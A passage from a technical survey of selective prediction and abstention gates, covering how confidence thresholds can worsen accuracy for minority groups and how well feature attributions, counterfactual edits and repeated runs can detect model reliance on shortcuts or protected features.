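Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, 2020) measured the effect on five datasets with known shortcuts. They trained standard models to minimise average error, divided the test cases into groups by label and shortcut, and tracked each group's accuracy as they raised the confidence threshold. The "worst group" is the one with the lowest accuracy before any rejections.

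| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Usual worst group | Its accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person blond? | Gender | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Background | Waterbirds on land | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Is there fluid around the lung? | Support device | Fluid but no device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Is the comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention it | Mixed |
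| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from, contradict or leave open another? | Negation words | Neutral pairs with negation | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. For blond men in CelebA, however, accuracy fell, because the model was more likely to be wrong about them when it was more confident. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. On MultiNLI, accuracy rose for every group, but some gained more than others. Reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the second-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

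In the X-ray dataset, a model can learn to look for a chest tube instead of fluid around the lung, because doctors often treat the fluid with a tube. The model then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube. Some of these patients have not yet been diagnosed or treated, so a correct result would be most useful for them. Raising the threshold did not reliably improve accuracy for patients with fluid but no tube.

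Jones and colleagues also compared each gate with a reference that released the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions but chose them at random, without regard to group. The gates did substantially worse than this reference for the worst-performing groups. They found the same general pattern when they measured confidence by randomly switching off parts of the network and checking how much the output varied.

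Their explanation uses a quantity called the margin, which is the confidence of a correct prediction and minus the confidence of a wrong one. Here confidence is on a scale where zero means complete uncertainty. A gate with threshold τ removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ. If F(m) is the share of a group's margins at or below m, the group's accuracy among the released cases is

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

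The numerator is the share of confident correct predictions, and the denominator adds the confident errors. Suppose that 95% of cases belong to a majority whose margins follow a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. The other 5% have the same spread but a mean of −0.5. Raising τ from 0 to 1 has these effects:

| | Accuracy at τ = 0 | Accuracy at τ = 1 | Coverage at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
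| Majority | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| Minority | 31% | 18% | 38% |
| All cases | 90% | 97% | 68% |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the gate worked well. Jones and colleagues proved that, for symmetric distributions meeting a mild condition on their shape, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts at 50% or more and decreases it if accuracy starts lower. This fits CelebA, where the worst group started below 50%. The result doesn't cover Waterbirds or CheXpert-device, where the worst groups started above 50% but had lopsided distributions with a long tail of confident errors.

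They tested GroupDRO, the training method from Wang and Lu's Waterbirds test, as a remedy. It made the groups' margin distributions much more alike. Worst-group accuracy then rose consistently as coverage fell, at close to the random reference's rate, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method needs group labels during training, so someone must already know about the shortcut. It also improves the accuracy of the released outputs more than it corrects what they are based on, as Wang and Lu found.

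### Newer evidence on abstention and shortcuts

Models trained on huge collections of captioned images have the same problem. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested three of them on Waterbirds without further training. Each model classified a photograph by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a waterbird". The gate used the gap between the scores of the top two classes. The paper also calls this gap the margin, but its margin does not depend on whether the prediction is correct.

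When OpenAI's CLIP model had two captions to choose from, "waterbird" and "landbird", its worst-group error rose from 57.2% to 60.8% as coverage fell from 89% to 69%, while its overall error fell from 27.9% to 24.6%. The other two models showed the same pattern. When the captions named 200 bird species instead, worst-group error started at about 31% or less and fell as the gate became stricter. This is roughly what we would expect from the 50% result of Jones and colleagues.

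Among correct predictions made with the species captions, the margin was larger for a bird on its usual background than for a bird on the other background about 70% of the time. So the gate was more likely to release a correct answer when the background supported it.

Sahoo and colleagues also moved birds between backgrounds while keeping their size and position fixed. Switching between land and water changed CLIP's margin 1.67 times as much as switching to another scene of the same type. The ratios for the other models were 1.56 and 1.39. This is good evidence that the background affects confidence, although artefacts from pasting the birds may account for some of the difference.

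Replacing the margin with the top class's raw score made coverage more even across groups on Waterbirds. At about 80% coverage, the margin left the least-covered group 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate, depending on the model. The raw score narrowed this gap to 4 to 6 points but raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, a dataset of everyday objects in six kinds of setting, the same change increased error in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. A designer could not have known from one dataset which score would work better on the other.

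Other methods supplement confidence with a second signal. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, add a measure of how unusual an image's internal features are for its predicted class. The combination ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons on altered or unfamiliar images, and the gains were largest where confidence had been least reliable. *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) looks for confident chest X-ray predictions that change when the image is slightly altered. Both signals can miss a shortcut, because a prediction based on a familiar hospital mark can have typical internal features and stay the same when the image is altered.

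Abstention can also harm a group even when the model makes no confident errors. If a model is mostly unsure about an under-represented group, the gate will withhold more of that group's results, and *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that this can widen existing disparities. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes abstaining only when the data for a subgroup are strong enough to rule out both possible predictions, so that small subgroups are not disadvantaged merely because they are small. The harm from a withheld result also depends on what the doctor or loan officer does next.

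### Doubt and reasons

A confidence gate needs no list of disallowed features. It can catch an error caused by a blurred X-ray, a rare disease or a typing mistake in an income field, as long as the problem lowers the model's confidence. A gate that checks only for a hospital's mark or a postcode would let all of these errors through. If the only aim is to reduce errors, an explanation-based gate therefore has to achieve lower selective risk than a confidence gate at the same coverage.

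An explanation-based gate can catch a correct answer that the model reached on a forbidden basis. Suppose a model denies an applicant with a repayment score of 0.08, her postcode was decisive, and she would have defaulted. Her denial counts as a success under selective risk. A better confidence estimate would not help, because the model's high confidence is justified. IFAC, Lenders and colleagues' gate, checks for uncertainty and unfairness separately.

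A confidence gate can increase the proportion of released outputs that rest on a shortcut. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-ray findings rest on a hospital's mark, all with confidence above 0.95, and 200 of the other 900 have confidence below 0.90. A threshold of 0.90 rejects only those 200, so findings that rest on the mark go from 10% of all findings to 12.5% of released ones, even if the overall error rate falls.

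## Feature attributions as a reason to reject

The gate in the loan example compared the size of the postcode's attribution with a fixed threshold of 0.05. A fixed threshold is awkward when contributions are much larger for some outputs than for others, so a designer may prefer the disallowed feature's share. This is the absolute value of its contribution divided by the sum of the absolute values of all features' contributions. The gate rejects the output if the share is above a cut-off such as 20%.

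### One output, two shares

A linear model's score is the sum of its feature values, each multiplied by a weight. A feature's contribution to one score is usually its weight times the difference between its value and its mean in a reference dataset. Suppose two permitted features contribute 0.30 and −0.10 to the score for one X-ray. The hospital's mark has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1 when present.

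| Reference images with the mark | Mark's contribution | Sum of absolute contributions | Mark's share | Gate at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 | 0.65 | 38% | Rejects |
| 90% | 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.05 | 0.45 | 11% | Releases |

The two rows differ only in their reference data. The model, the image and the score are the same, and removing the mark would lower the score by 0.5 in both. The gate stops rejecting this output once 80% of the reference images have the mark, so a hospital that refreshed its reference data with its own recent images could stop the rejection without changing the model. The gate would then start wrongly rejecting images without the mark. If 90% of the reference images had the mark, an image without it would get a contribution of −0.45, a 53% share if the other contributions stayed the same.

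The mark's share also depends on the permitted features. If they contributed 1.50 and −0.50, the mark's 0.25 would be only 11% of the total in absolute terms, but it would move the score by the same amount. That could still change the result if the score were close to the decision threshold.

### How the methods compute contributions

A neural network has no single weight for each feature, so researchers have developed other ways to compute each feature's contribution. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a linear model. For a text, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The linear model's weights for the most important words are the attribution. For an image,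 LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words, so it can miss anything that isn't confined to a few patches, such as the sepia tone that leads a classifier to label a photograph "retro".

SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and fills in the missing ones from the reference data. A feature's contribution is the average change in the output when SHAP adds it. With many features there are too many orders to try, so SHAP estimates the average from a sample.

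If an applicant's postcode and bank branch were each enough to lower her score from 0.53 to 0.46, SHAP would split the 0.07 drop equally between them. Whichever feature SHAP adds first lowers the score by 0.07, and the second has no further effect, so each gets an average of −0.035. Both contributions are smaller in magnitude than the lender's threshold of 0.05, so the gate would still release the denial unless it added up the contributions of features that carry the same information.

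Integrated Gradients needs access to the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each feature. It starts from a baseline input b, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. The contribution of feature j is

(xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα,

which is the distance the feature moves times the average sensitivity along the way. Many saliency maps display numbers of this kind. The simplest uses only the gradient at the real image, and a variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of it.

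### A simulated test of trust

Ribeiro and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing an attribution gate. They trained four kinds of classifier to label book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, and declared a random 25% of the features untrustworthy. If removing all of those features changed a prediction, they labelled the prediction untrustworthy. This criterion applies the counterfactual definition of reliance to a group of features.

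A simulated user then had to guess the label from an attribution with at most ten features. The user removed untrustworthy features from LIME's linear model and mistrusted the prediction if this changed the linear model's output. LIME had a higher F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) than three other explanation methods for all four classifiers on both sets of reviews.

So this experiment did test for forbidden reliance, and the result favours premise 2. It is weaker evidence for premise 3, because the F1 scores are for the trustworthy predictions. If 360 of 400 predictions were trustworthy, a user who trusted all 400 would have 90% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of about 95%, but would catch none of the untrustworthy ones. Some of the comparison methods were also weak. One picked ten features at random, and the simulated user mistrusted the prediction if any of them was untrustworthy,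 which would happen about 94% of the time whatever the model had relied on.

The experiment also suggests the simpler gate of removing the untrustworthy features and running the classifier again. Ribeiro and colleagues labeled each prediction this way, whereas LIME used 15,000 samples to estimate whether the prediction depended on those features.

### Attributions as predictors of error

Several other studies with favourable results used explanations to predict whether an output was wrong. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) used LIME or SHAP to compute how much each word contributed to a language model's answer to a question about a passage. They added up the contributions by type of word, such as proper nouns in the question. They then trained a second model on 500 labelled examples to predict whether an answer was correct from these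 sums and simpler features, such as the first model's confidence and the length of the passage.

The table shows answer quality when a gate releases only the 25% of answers it ranks highest. The scores measure overlap with the correct answer, and 100 is perfect.

| Questions | Confidence only | Second model without attributions | Second model with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adversarial | 72.4 | 82.9 | 92.3 |
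| TriviaQA | 82.1 | 84.2 | 85.4 |
| HotpotQA | 79.7 | 80.3 | 82.6 |

With LIME, the gate beat a confidence gate at the same coverage on all three sets. The middle column shows that the attributions added information that the other features lacked. The gain was large only on the adversarial set, where each passage ends with a planted sentence that resembles the question but contains a wrong answer. A wrong answer there often means that the model relied on the planted sentence, so errors and bad reliance largely coincide.

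Still, the second model learned to recognise errors, not reliance on forbidden features. It also seems to have learned the signs of one particular fault. When Ye and Durrett trained it on the adversarial questions and tested it on the other two sets, it did worse than confidence alone.

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried a similar idea on a network that steers a car from camera images. They trained a second network to predict the steering error from the first network's saliency map, and counted an error of more than five degrees as unsafe. For steering angles up to 30 degrees, the second network detected 42% of unsafe errors, while a version that used the camera images instead detected 18%. For angles between 60 and 90 degrees, both versions detected 68%. The results were preliminary, and the paper includes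 no false-alarm rate, so the detection rates don't show how well either version distinguished unsafe errors from safe ones.

The reject rule in *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models* uses a different kind of explanation, a set of predicted attributes. A network takes an image of a German traffic sign and predicts both the sign's type and its attributes, such as colour, shape, digits and symbols. The rule accepts the predicted type only if the attributes fit that type and no other. If the network predicts "speed limit 80" but detects only the digit 0, the rule rejects the prediction.

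In the most accurate version, the network used the predicted attributes to choose the type of sign. Rejecting 11.7% of predictions raised accuracy from 98.0% to 99.4%. These figures imply that the rule caught about 70% of the errors, but that nearly nine in ten rejected predictions were correct. In another version, the network predicted the attributes and the type of sign separately, and the rule raised accuracy from 92.3% to 98.1%. The attributes did not influence the predicted type in that version, so they could not have shown what the prediction was based on. The rule detects inconsistency, which is a useful sign of error, but a network that recognised stop signs by the building behind them would pass as long as it also found the right colour, shape and symbol.

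### Rejecting poor explanations

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* proposes REX, a gate that withholds a prediction if its explanation is poor. REX is a classifier that takes in the attribution and two measures of its quality, faithfulness and stability. An attribution is faithful if changing the features with non-zero contributions changes the output, while changing the other features has little effect. It is stable if repeated runs of the attribution method give similar results.

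Two of the test datasets involve forbidden features. The list of irrelevant features is sex, race and native country for Adult, which is about income, and sex and race for COMPAS, which is about reoffending. REX separated good explanations from poor ones with an AUROC of 0.94 on Adult and 0.99 on COMPAS. The model's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.58 on Adult.

These scores don't show that a gate can detect reliance on race, because none of the labels behind them depended on whether changing the person's race would have changed the prediction. A good explanation had to be plausible, faithful and stable. It counted as plausible if more than half of the listed features had the right kind of contribution, which for an irrelevant feature meant zero. On Adult, an explanation could therefore give race a large contribution and still be plausible, provided that sex and native country had none.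 REX also received the same attributions that determined the plausibility labels, so part of its success was relearning the labelling rule.

REX did less well with labels from real people. Football fans rated explanations for a model that estimates how likely a shot is to become a goal. REX had an AUROC of 0.64 for predicting which explanations they would find poor, compared with 0.46 for confidence. But people can dislike an accurate explanation because they would have reasoned differently, or approve of an inaccurate one because it sounds sensible. A gate trained on their ratings would withhold explanations that people find unconvincing, and these may not be the ones for outputs that rest on a forbidden feature.

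### Planted shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested attributions on models with known faults. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of a single class. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images it had placed in other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the signal's class, they classed the model as spurious. A normal model had a rate below 10% for every signal and class.

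For images with the tag, the ideal attribution for a spurious model highlights only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar the real attributions were to this ideal, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. They made the same comparison for normal models, which were given images with the tag but didn't use it.

| Method | Hand X-rays, spurious model | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, spurious model | Dogs, normal model |
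|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A gate needs the spurious and normal columns to be far apart. They differ moderately on the hand X-rays and almost not at all on the dogs, where the plain gradient pointed to the tag slightly more when the model ignored it. These averages don't give the detection and false-alarm rates of an actual gate, but they suggest that a gate with a high detection rate would also reject many acceptable outputs. The blurred background was harder still to detect, and every method struggled to reveal it even when the researchers knew what to look for.

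Adebayo and colleagues also considered a person who doesn't know about the shortcut and sees only images without it. They compared the spurious model's attributions for such images with a normal model's, and concluded that the difference would not reveal the fault. This matters a great deal for an audit but less for a gate, because a tag that isn't in the image can't have added to the score, so releasing that output is usually right. The gate's problem is instead that unknown shortcuts aren't on its list, so it would release an output that rested on an unlisted tag even if the attribution clearly highlighted the tag.

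A person who looks at the attributions might notice an unlisted shortcut. To test this, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. Among those who didn't, the median rating for models that relied on spurious signals was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with no explanation. So explanations made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model.

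With the warning, the median fell to 2 for TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user names in advance, but stayed at 3 for SmoothGrad. Even people who knew there might be a shortcut did not reliably reject the model after seeing its saliency maps.

An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues had a more encouraging result. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible factor and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. Nobody had told the students about the snow, but it is easy to see, and it had caused two of the ten predictions to be wrong. People can apparently discover a shortcut from attributions when it is this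 conspicuous. Participants in both experiments judged a whole model, which is easier than deciding whether one output depends on the shortcut.

### An impossibility theorem

Better attribution methods might reduce these errors, but there is a limit to what some of them can do. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a result about methods with two properties. A method is complete if the contributions always add up to the difference between this output and the average output over the reference data:

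Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's contribution is what it would be if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

The theorem concerns one input, one feature and a range of values around the feature's current value. Take any two patterns for how the output varies with the feature inside that range, such as flat and rising. The theorem makes two assumptions. Some of the reference data must lie outside the range, and the class of possible models must include models that follow either pattern inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. Now consider any test that tries to tell the two patterns apart using only the attribution. If it is meant to reject the rising pattern and release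 the flat one, then

lowest detection rate ≤ highest false-alarm rate.

The left side is the test's detection rate on the rising model that is hardest to catch, and the right side is its false-alarm rate on the flat model most likely to trigger it. A coin toss makes the two sides equal, so by this worst-case standard no test based on the attribution can beat guessing.

Suppose a lender replaces postcode with an area index from 0 to 1, and the reference applicants are spread evenly along it. Two models use only this index, and their scores change linearly between the values shown.

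| Area index | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.635 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.635 |
| Model B | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

An applicant at 0.5 scores 0.46 under both models, and the lender denies the loan because the threshold is 0.50. Moving her to 0.6 makes no difference under model A but gets her the loan under model B. But both models have an average score of 0.53, so by completeness both attributions are 0.46 − 0.53 = −0.07. A gate that uses only the attribution has to treat the two denials alike.

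The general proof works the same way. The model can take almost any shape outside the range, so changing it there can always raise or lower its average enough to give the attribution any chosen value, without changing anything inside the range. Linearity extends the argument to inputs with many features, because a feature that acts alone must get the same contribution whatever other features are present.

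### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer once the reference data are taken into account. It also covers only changes within a range that leaves out some of the reference data. In the example, model A's denial does depend on the area index if the lender compares 0.5 with 1, where the score is 0.635. The theorem doesn't settle the question for a lender that cares about every value in the reference data.

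A mark that is either present or absent has no nearby values. If its effect doesn't depend on the rest of the image, completeness and linearity imply that its contribution is the effect times (1 − p), where p is the share of reference images with the mark. In the worked example, dividing the contribution by (1 − p) gives the true effect of 0.5 in both cases (0.25 / 0.5 and 0.05 / 0.1). A gate could make this correction to avoid the problem of the changing reference data. In a neural network, however, the mark's effect usually depends on the rest of the image, which makes the correction unreliable.

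The plain gradient is neither complete nor dependent on reference data. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it always gives the right answer for a small enough change to the input, but removing a hospital's mark is rarely a small change.

To test whether the theorem's worst cases occur in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. For a sample of test inputs, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output varied an unusual amount. SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions predicted this about as well as random guessing in almost every case.

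On tabular data, LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient sometimes did much better, but nothing indicated in advance when they would. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image result is weaker evidence against gating than it seems, because each feature was a single pixel, while a gate would add up the contributions of all the pixels in a hospital's mark. The tabular results are harder to dismiss, because a credit model's features are much like those in the experiment.

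### Correlated features

Lenders often have correlated features, such as postcode and income. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do, stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce, and complete if it decides the order of every pair. This sense of completeness is unrelated to the one in the other theorem.

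The proof is short. When two features, such as postcode and income, are strongly correlated, training can produce one model in which postcode matters more and another in which income matters more. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say postcode. A stable ranking must then put postcode first for both models, which is unfaithful to the second.

If two correlated features are about equally useful, training with a different random seed reverses their order of importance half the time. Caraker and colleagues found this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They conclude that when a proxy and a permitted feature are correlated and similarly important, an audit of a single model is no better than chance at determining which matters more.

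This theorem is only a limited objection to a gate, because it concerns a feature's overall importance across many retrained models, whereas a gate checks single outputs of the one model in use. If retraining makes the model rely on income instead of postcode, the attributions should change, and both audits may be right about the models they examined. A lender would have to test the gate again after each retraining, since a threshold that worked for the old model may not suit the new one.

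Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 separately trained models, which gives a stable result and shows features that can't be separated as tied. Averaging makes sense for describing what a training procedure tends to produce, but it would be a mistake for a gate, because the average could show a tie between postcode and income when the deployed model had used only postcode.

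### Asking a precise question

Bilodeau and colleagues don't conclude that nobody can find out whether an output depends on a feature. They recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model repeatedly with different values of the feature. They also proved how well this works for a model whose output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. Suppose the aim is to detect whether moving the feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. With n randomly chosen values, the detection rate is at least

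1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ,

and there are no false alarms for models whose output stays constant. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each run has a 40% chance of exposing the dependence, so five runs give a detection rate of 92%.

The number of model runs needed rises steeply when several features have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark. But that estimate is for searching every combination of values. If the hospital can specify what should replace the mark, such as the plain background around it, one extra run is enough to test that replacement.

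Attributions don't necessarily save computation. LIME and SHAP also run the model many times, and Ye and Durrett name the computation this takes as a limitation of their method. Gradient methods are faster, but a lender that buys scores from a vendor usually can't access the gradients.

Attributions may be more useful for deciding which features to change. For example, one applicant's postcode and bank branch each contributed −0.035, which would be a good reason to change both at once.

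## Changing the feature and running the model again

A gate doesn't have to estimate how much a feature contributed. It can copy the input, change the disallowed feature, run the model on the copy, and reject the original output if the result moves too far. With k edited copies x₁ to xₖ and a threshold t, the gate rejects when

max |f(x) − f(xᵢ)| > t,

which costs k extra runs. This is almost the definition of reliance, so premise 2 nearly takes care of itself if the edit changes only the feature and the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Edits to text and images rarely meet the first condition, and language models often fail the second.

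### A table row, a text and an image

The applicant from postcode A scored 0.46. The lender makes two copies of the application, changing the postcode to B in one and C in the other, and they score 0.48 and 0.53. The largest change is 0.07, so a gate with t = 0.05 rejects the denial. A lender with customers in thousands of postcodes would have to pick a few to compare.

Sometimes other columns have to change as well. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) describes a procedure that flips the protected attribute, updates the features that depend on it, and compares the decisions. If a record changes from male to female, "husband" should become "wife". *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) goes further and uses a causal model to recalculate the person's other features after the attribute changes. If that model is wrong about how sex affects income, the gate will compare the applicant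 with the wrong person. The paper also counts changes from a negative to a positive decision separately from changes in the other direction, so a lender worried mainly about unfair denials could gate only the first kind.

For text, the program first has to find the words that reveal the feature. *BiasRV* (Yang, Asyrofi and Lo, 2021) presents a run-time check for a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The tool finds a person's name and the pronouns that refer to that person, then writes 30 versions of the review with male names and 30 with female names. It raises an alarm if the shares of the two sets labelled positive differ by more than 10 percentage points. The classifier labelled one favourable review that mentioned the musician Dee Snider as positive, and still did so when any of 30 male names replaced his, but it switched to negative for all 30 female names.

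Of 25,000 reviews, only 3,042 contained a name or pronoun that the tool could change, and it raised 15 alarms. The experiment could not measure a false-alarm rate because its only standard for a biased prediction was the alarm itself. Checking every version added 6.8 times the computation needed to classify the original. Trying up to four versions per gender first, and running the rest only if those disagreed, reduced the extra computation by 74% but missed 6.7% of the biased predictions, probably one of the 15.

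One edited copy may be enough if the mark's location in the image is known, but otherwise the program has to search for it. *Which Modality Decides?* searches with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The generator redraws small windows of the image, and the search favours edits that make the classifier's original answer less likely. It accepts an edit only if the predicted class changes and stays changed when the generator adds noise and reconstructs the image several times. Together with a similar search through the text, this takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor. The paper therefore favours offline auditing, though a radiology department might tolerate a minute's delay on a scan that nobody will read for an hour.

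### When the model disagrees with itself

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its answer can change even if the input stays the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of sixteen invented patients, without changing anything between runs. The agent's action differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

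A gate that ran each version once and rejected every changed action would therefore reject 8.7% of this agent's outputs even if the agent ignored race completely. Real reliance barely raises that figure. If the agent recommends an opioid with probability p for the patient as described and q for the edited patient, the chance that two single runs disagree is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

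The part in square brackets is the disagreement between runs of the same version. If p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, this alone gives 25%, and the 10-point effect of race adds only one point, for a total of 26%.

An auditor can avoid this problem by running each version once per patient and looking at the direction of the changes across many patients. A gate is judging the output for a single patient, so it needs repeated runs. Distinguishing a probability of 0.8 from one of 0.9, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate, takes about 200 runs of each version by the usual formula for comparing two proportions.

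Taking the majority answer of five runs removed 39% of the self-disagreement in Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model, which would leave a rate of about 5%. Setting the temperature (how much randomness the model uses) to zero stopped the self-disagreement in three of four locally run models over five repetitions, but a vendor-hosted model still changed its answers. Even a repeatable model can be so nearly tied between two answers that any small edit changes its answer.

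A better option is to compare the probabilities the model gives each answer, where the vendor provides them. A single pair of runs would then show a drop from 0.95 to 0.85, even though the drop wouldn't change a yes to a no.

### When any edit would change the answer

Replacing "he" with "she" also changes the wording, and repeated runs don't correct for this other source of error. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. In a second experiment, on treatment decisions, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than random variation could explain, but in 12 of those 14, the change was no larger than the change from a paraphrase. The paraphrases in that experiment changed about as many words as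 the gender edits did, because longer edits change more answers.

An answer may change both when a male patient is changed to female and when the notes are reworded. By the plain definition, this answer relies on gender, because a woman with the same symptoms would have got a different one. It seems right for the gate to reject it, since it is too fragile to act on, but wrong to record the rejection as sex discrimination, since rewording the notes also changes the answer.

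To separate the two, a gate can run control edits. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) makes 20 random word substitutions per case, each the same length as the name swap and in the same part of the text. It counts a case towards bias if the swap changes the verdict more often than the random edits do on average. This is a reasonable statistic over many cases, but it would be a poor rule for a gate, because a single swap that changes the verdict would count even if 19 of the 20 random edits changed it too. A gate would need a stricter rule, such as requiring that at most one of the 20 random edits changes the verdict. This would take 21 extra runs per output.

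The result also depends on which edit is made. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares ways of signalling the same group, such as names and past conversations. For GPT-5.2, the results varied 5 to 18 times more between cues than between repeated runs. A gate that tried only one "Black" name and one "white" name could be measuring an effect specific to those names, which is a good reason for *BiasRV* to use 30.

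In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 language models, in 24 configurations, the same pain cases with the patient's race and sex changed, and compared answers generated with the same random seed. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and every difference in rated pain was within one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less precise, and the smaller study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. These results are averages, so they could hide cases where race changed the answers in opposite directions. Still, if reliance is this rare in recent models, most of the changed answers such a gate finds will be noise.

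### Flagging an unusual mix of image and text

*Which Modality Decides?* searches for edits that change an output's class, measures how much of the change came from the image and how much from the text, and flags outputs for which the mix is unusual. Rejecting every output whose class can be changed would reject nearly all of them, because the search almost always finds such an edit.

Suppose a classifier reads an X-ray and a report and predicts "abnormal". The search produces an edited image and an edited report, and the program scores all four combinations of original and edited inputs. The score is the log-odds of the original prediction, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the classifier assigns to "abnormal".

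| | Original report | Edited report |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Edited image | −0.5 | −1.0 |

With both the image and the report edited, restoring the image alone adds 3.6 and restoring the report alone adds 0.5. Restoring both adds 4.0, which is 0.1 less than the sum of the separate effects, so the interaction between them is −0.1. The two separate effects and the interaction make up the output's reliance profile. The image accounts for 86% of the total of their absolute values, the report for 12% and the interaction for 2%.

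The program then compares the profile with those of a reference set of ordinary inputs. It measures how far away the 25th most similar reference profile is, does the same for each reference input, and computes the rank

α = (1 + m) / (n + 1),

where m is the number of the n reference inputs that are at least as unusual as this one. The reviewer sees the output if α is no higher than the review threshold. With 100 reference X-rays and a threshold of 0.10, that means at most nine of them can be as unusual.

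For ordinary X-rays, the image's average share was 19%. A planted hospital mark raised it to 78%, which made the marked X-rays easy to spot. At the 0.10 threshold, the method flagged every evaluated image shortcut in both the digit and the X-ray data, and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms.

However, the test included only ten ordinary X-rays. Even if the false-alarm rate were 26%, a test of that size would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time.

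The test cases were also easier than those a hospital would face. They included only outputs that followed the shortcut when the other evidence contradicted it, so the experiment didn't test correct findings that relied on the mark. The marks were also rare, appearing in 6% of the X-ray studies and 2% of the digit inputs for each type. If 30 of the 100 reference X-rays had carried the mark, a marked image would have had at least 25 close neighbours and would have looked typical. A gate of this kind could therefore miss a mark from a hospital that sends a third of the scans, even if it catches one from a hospital that sends a few a month.

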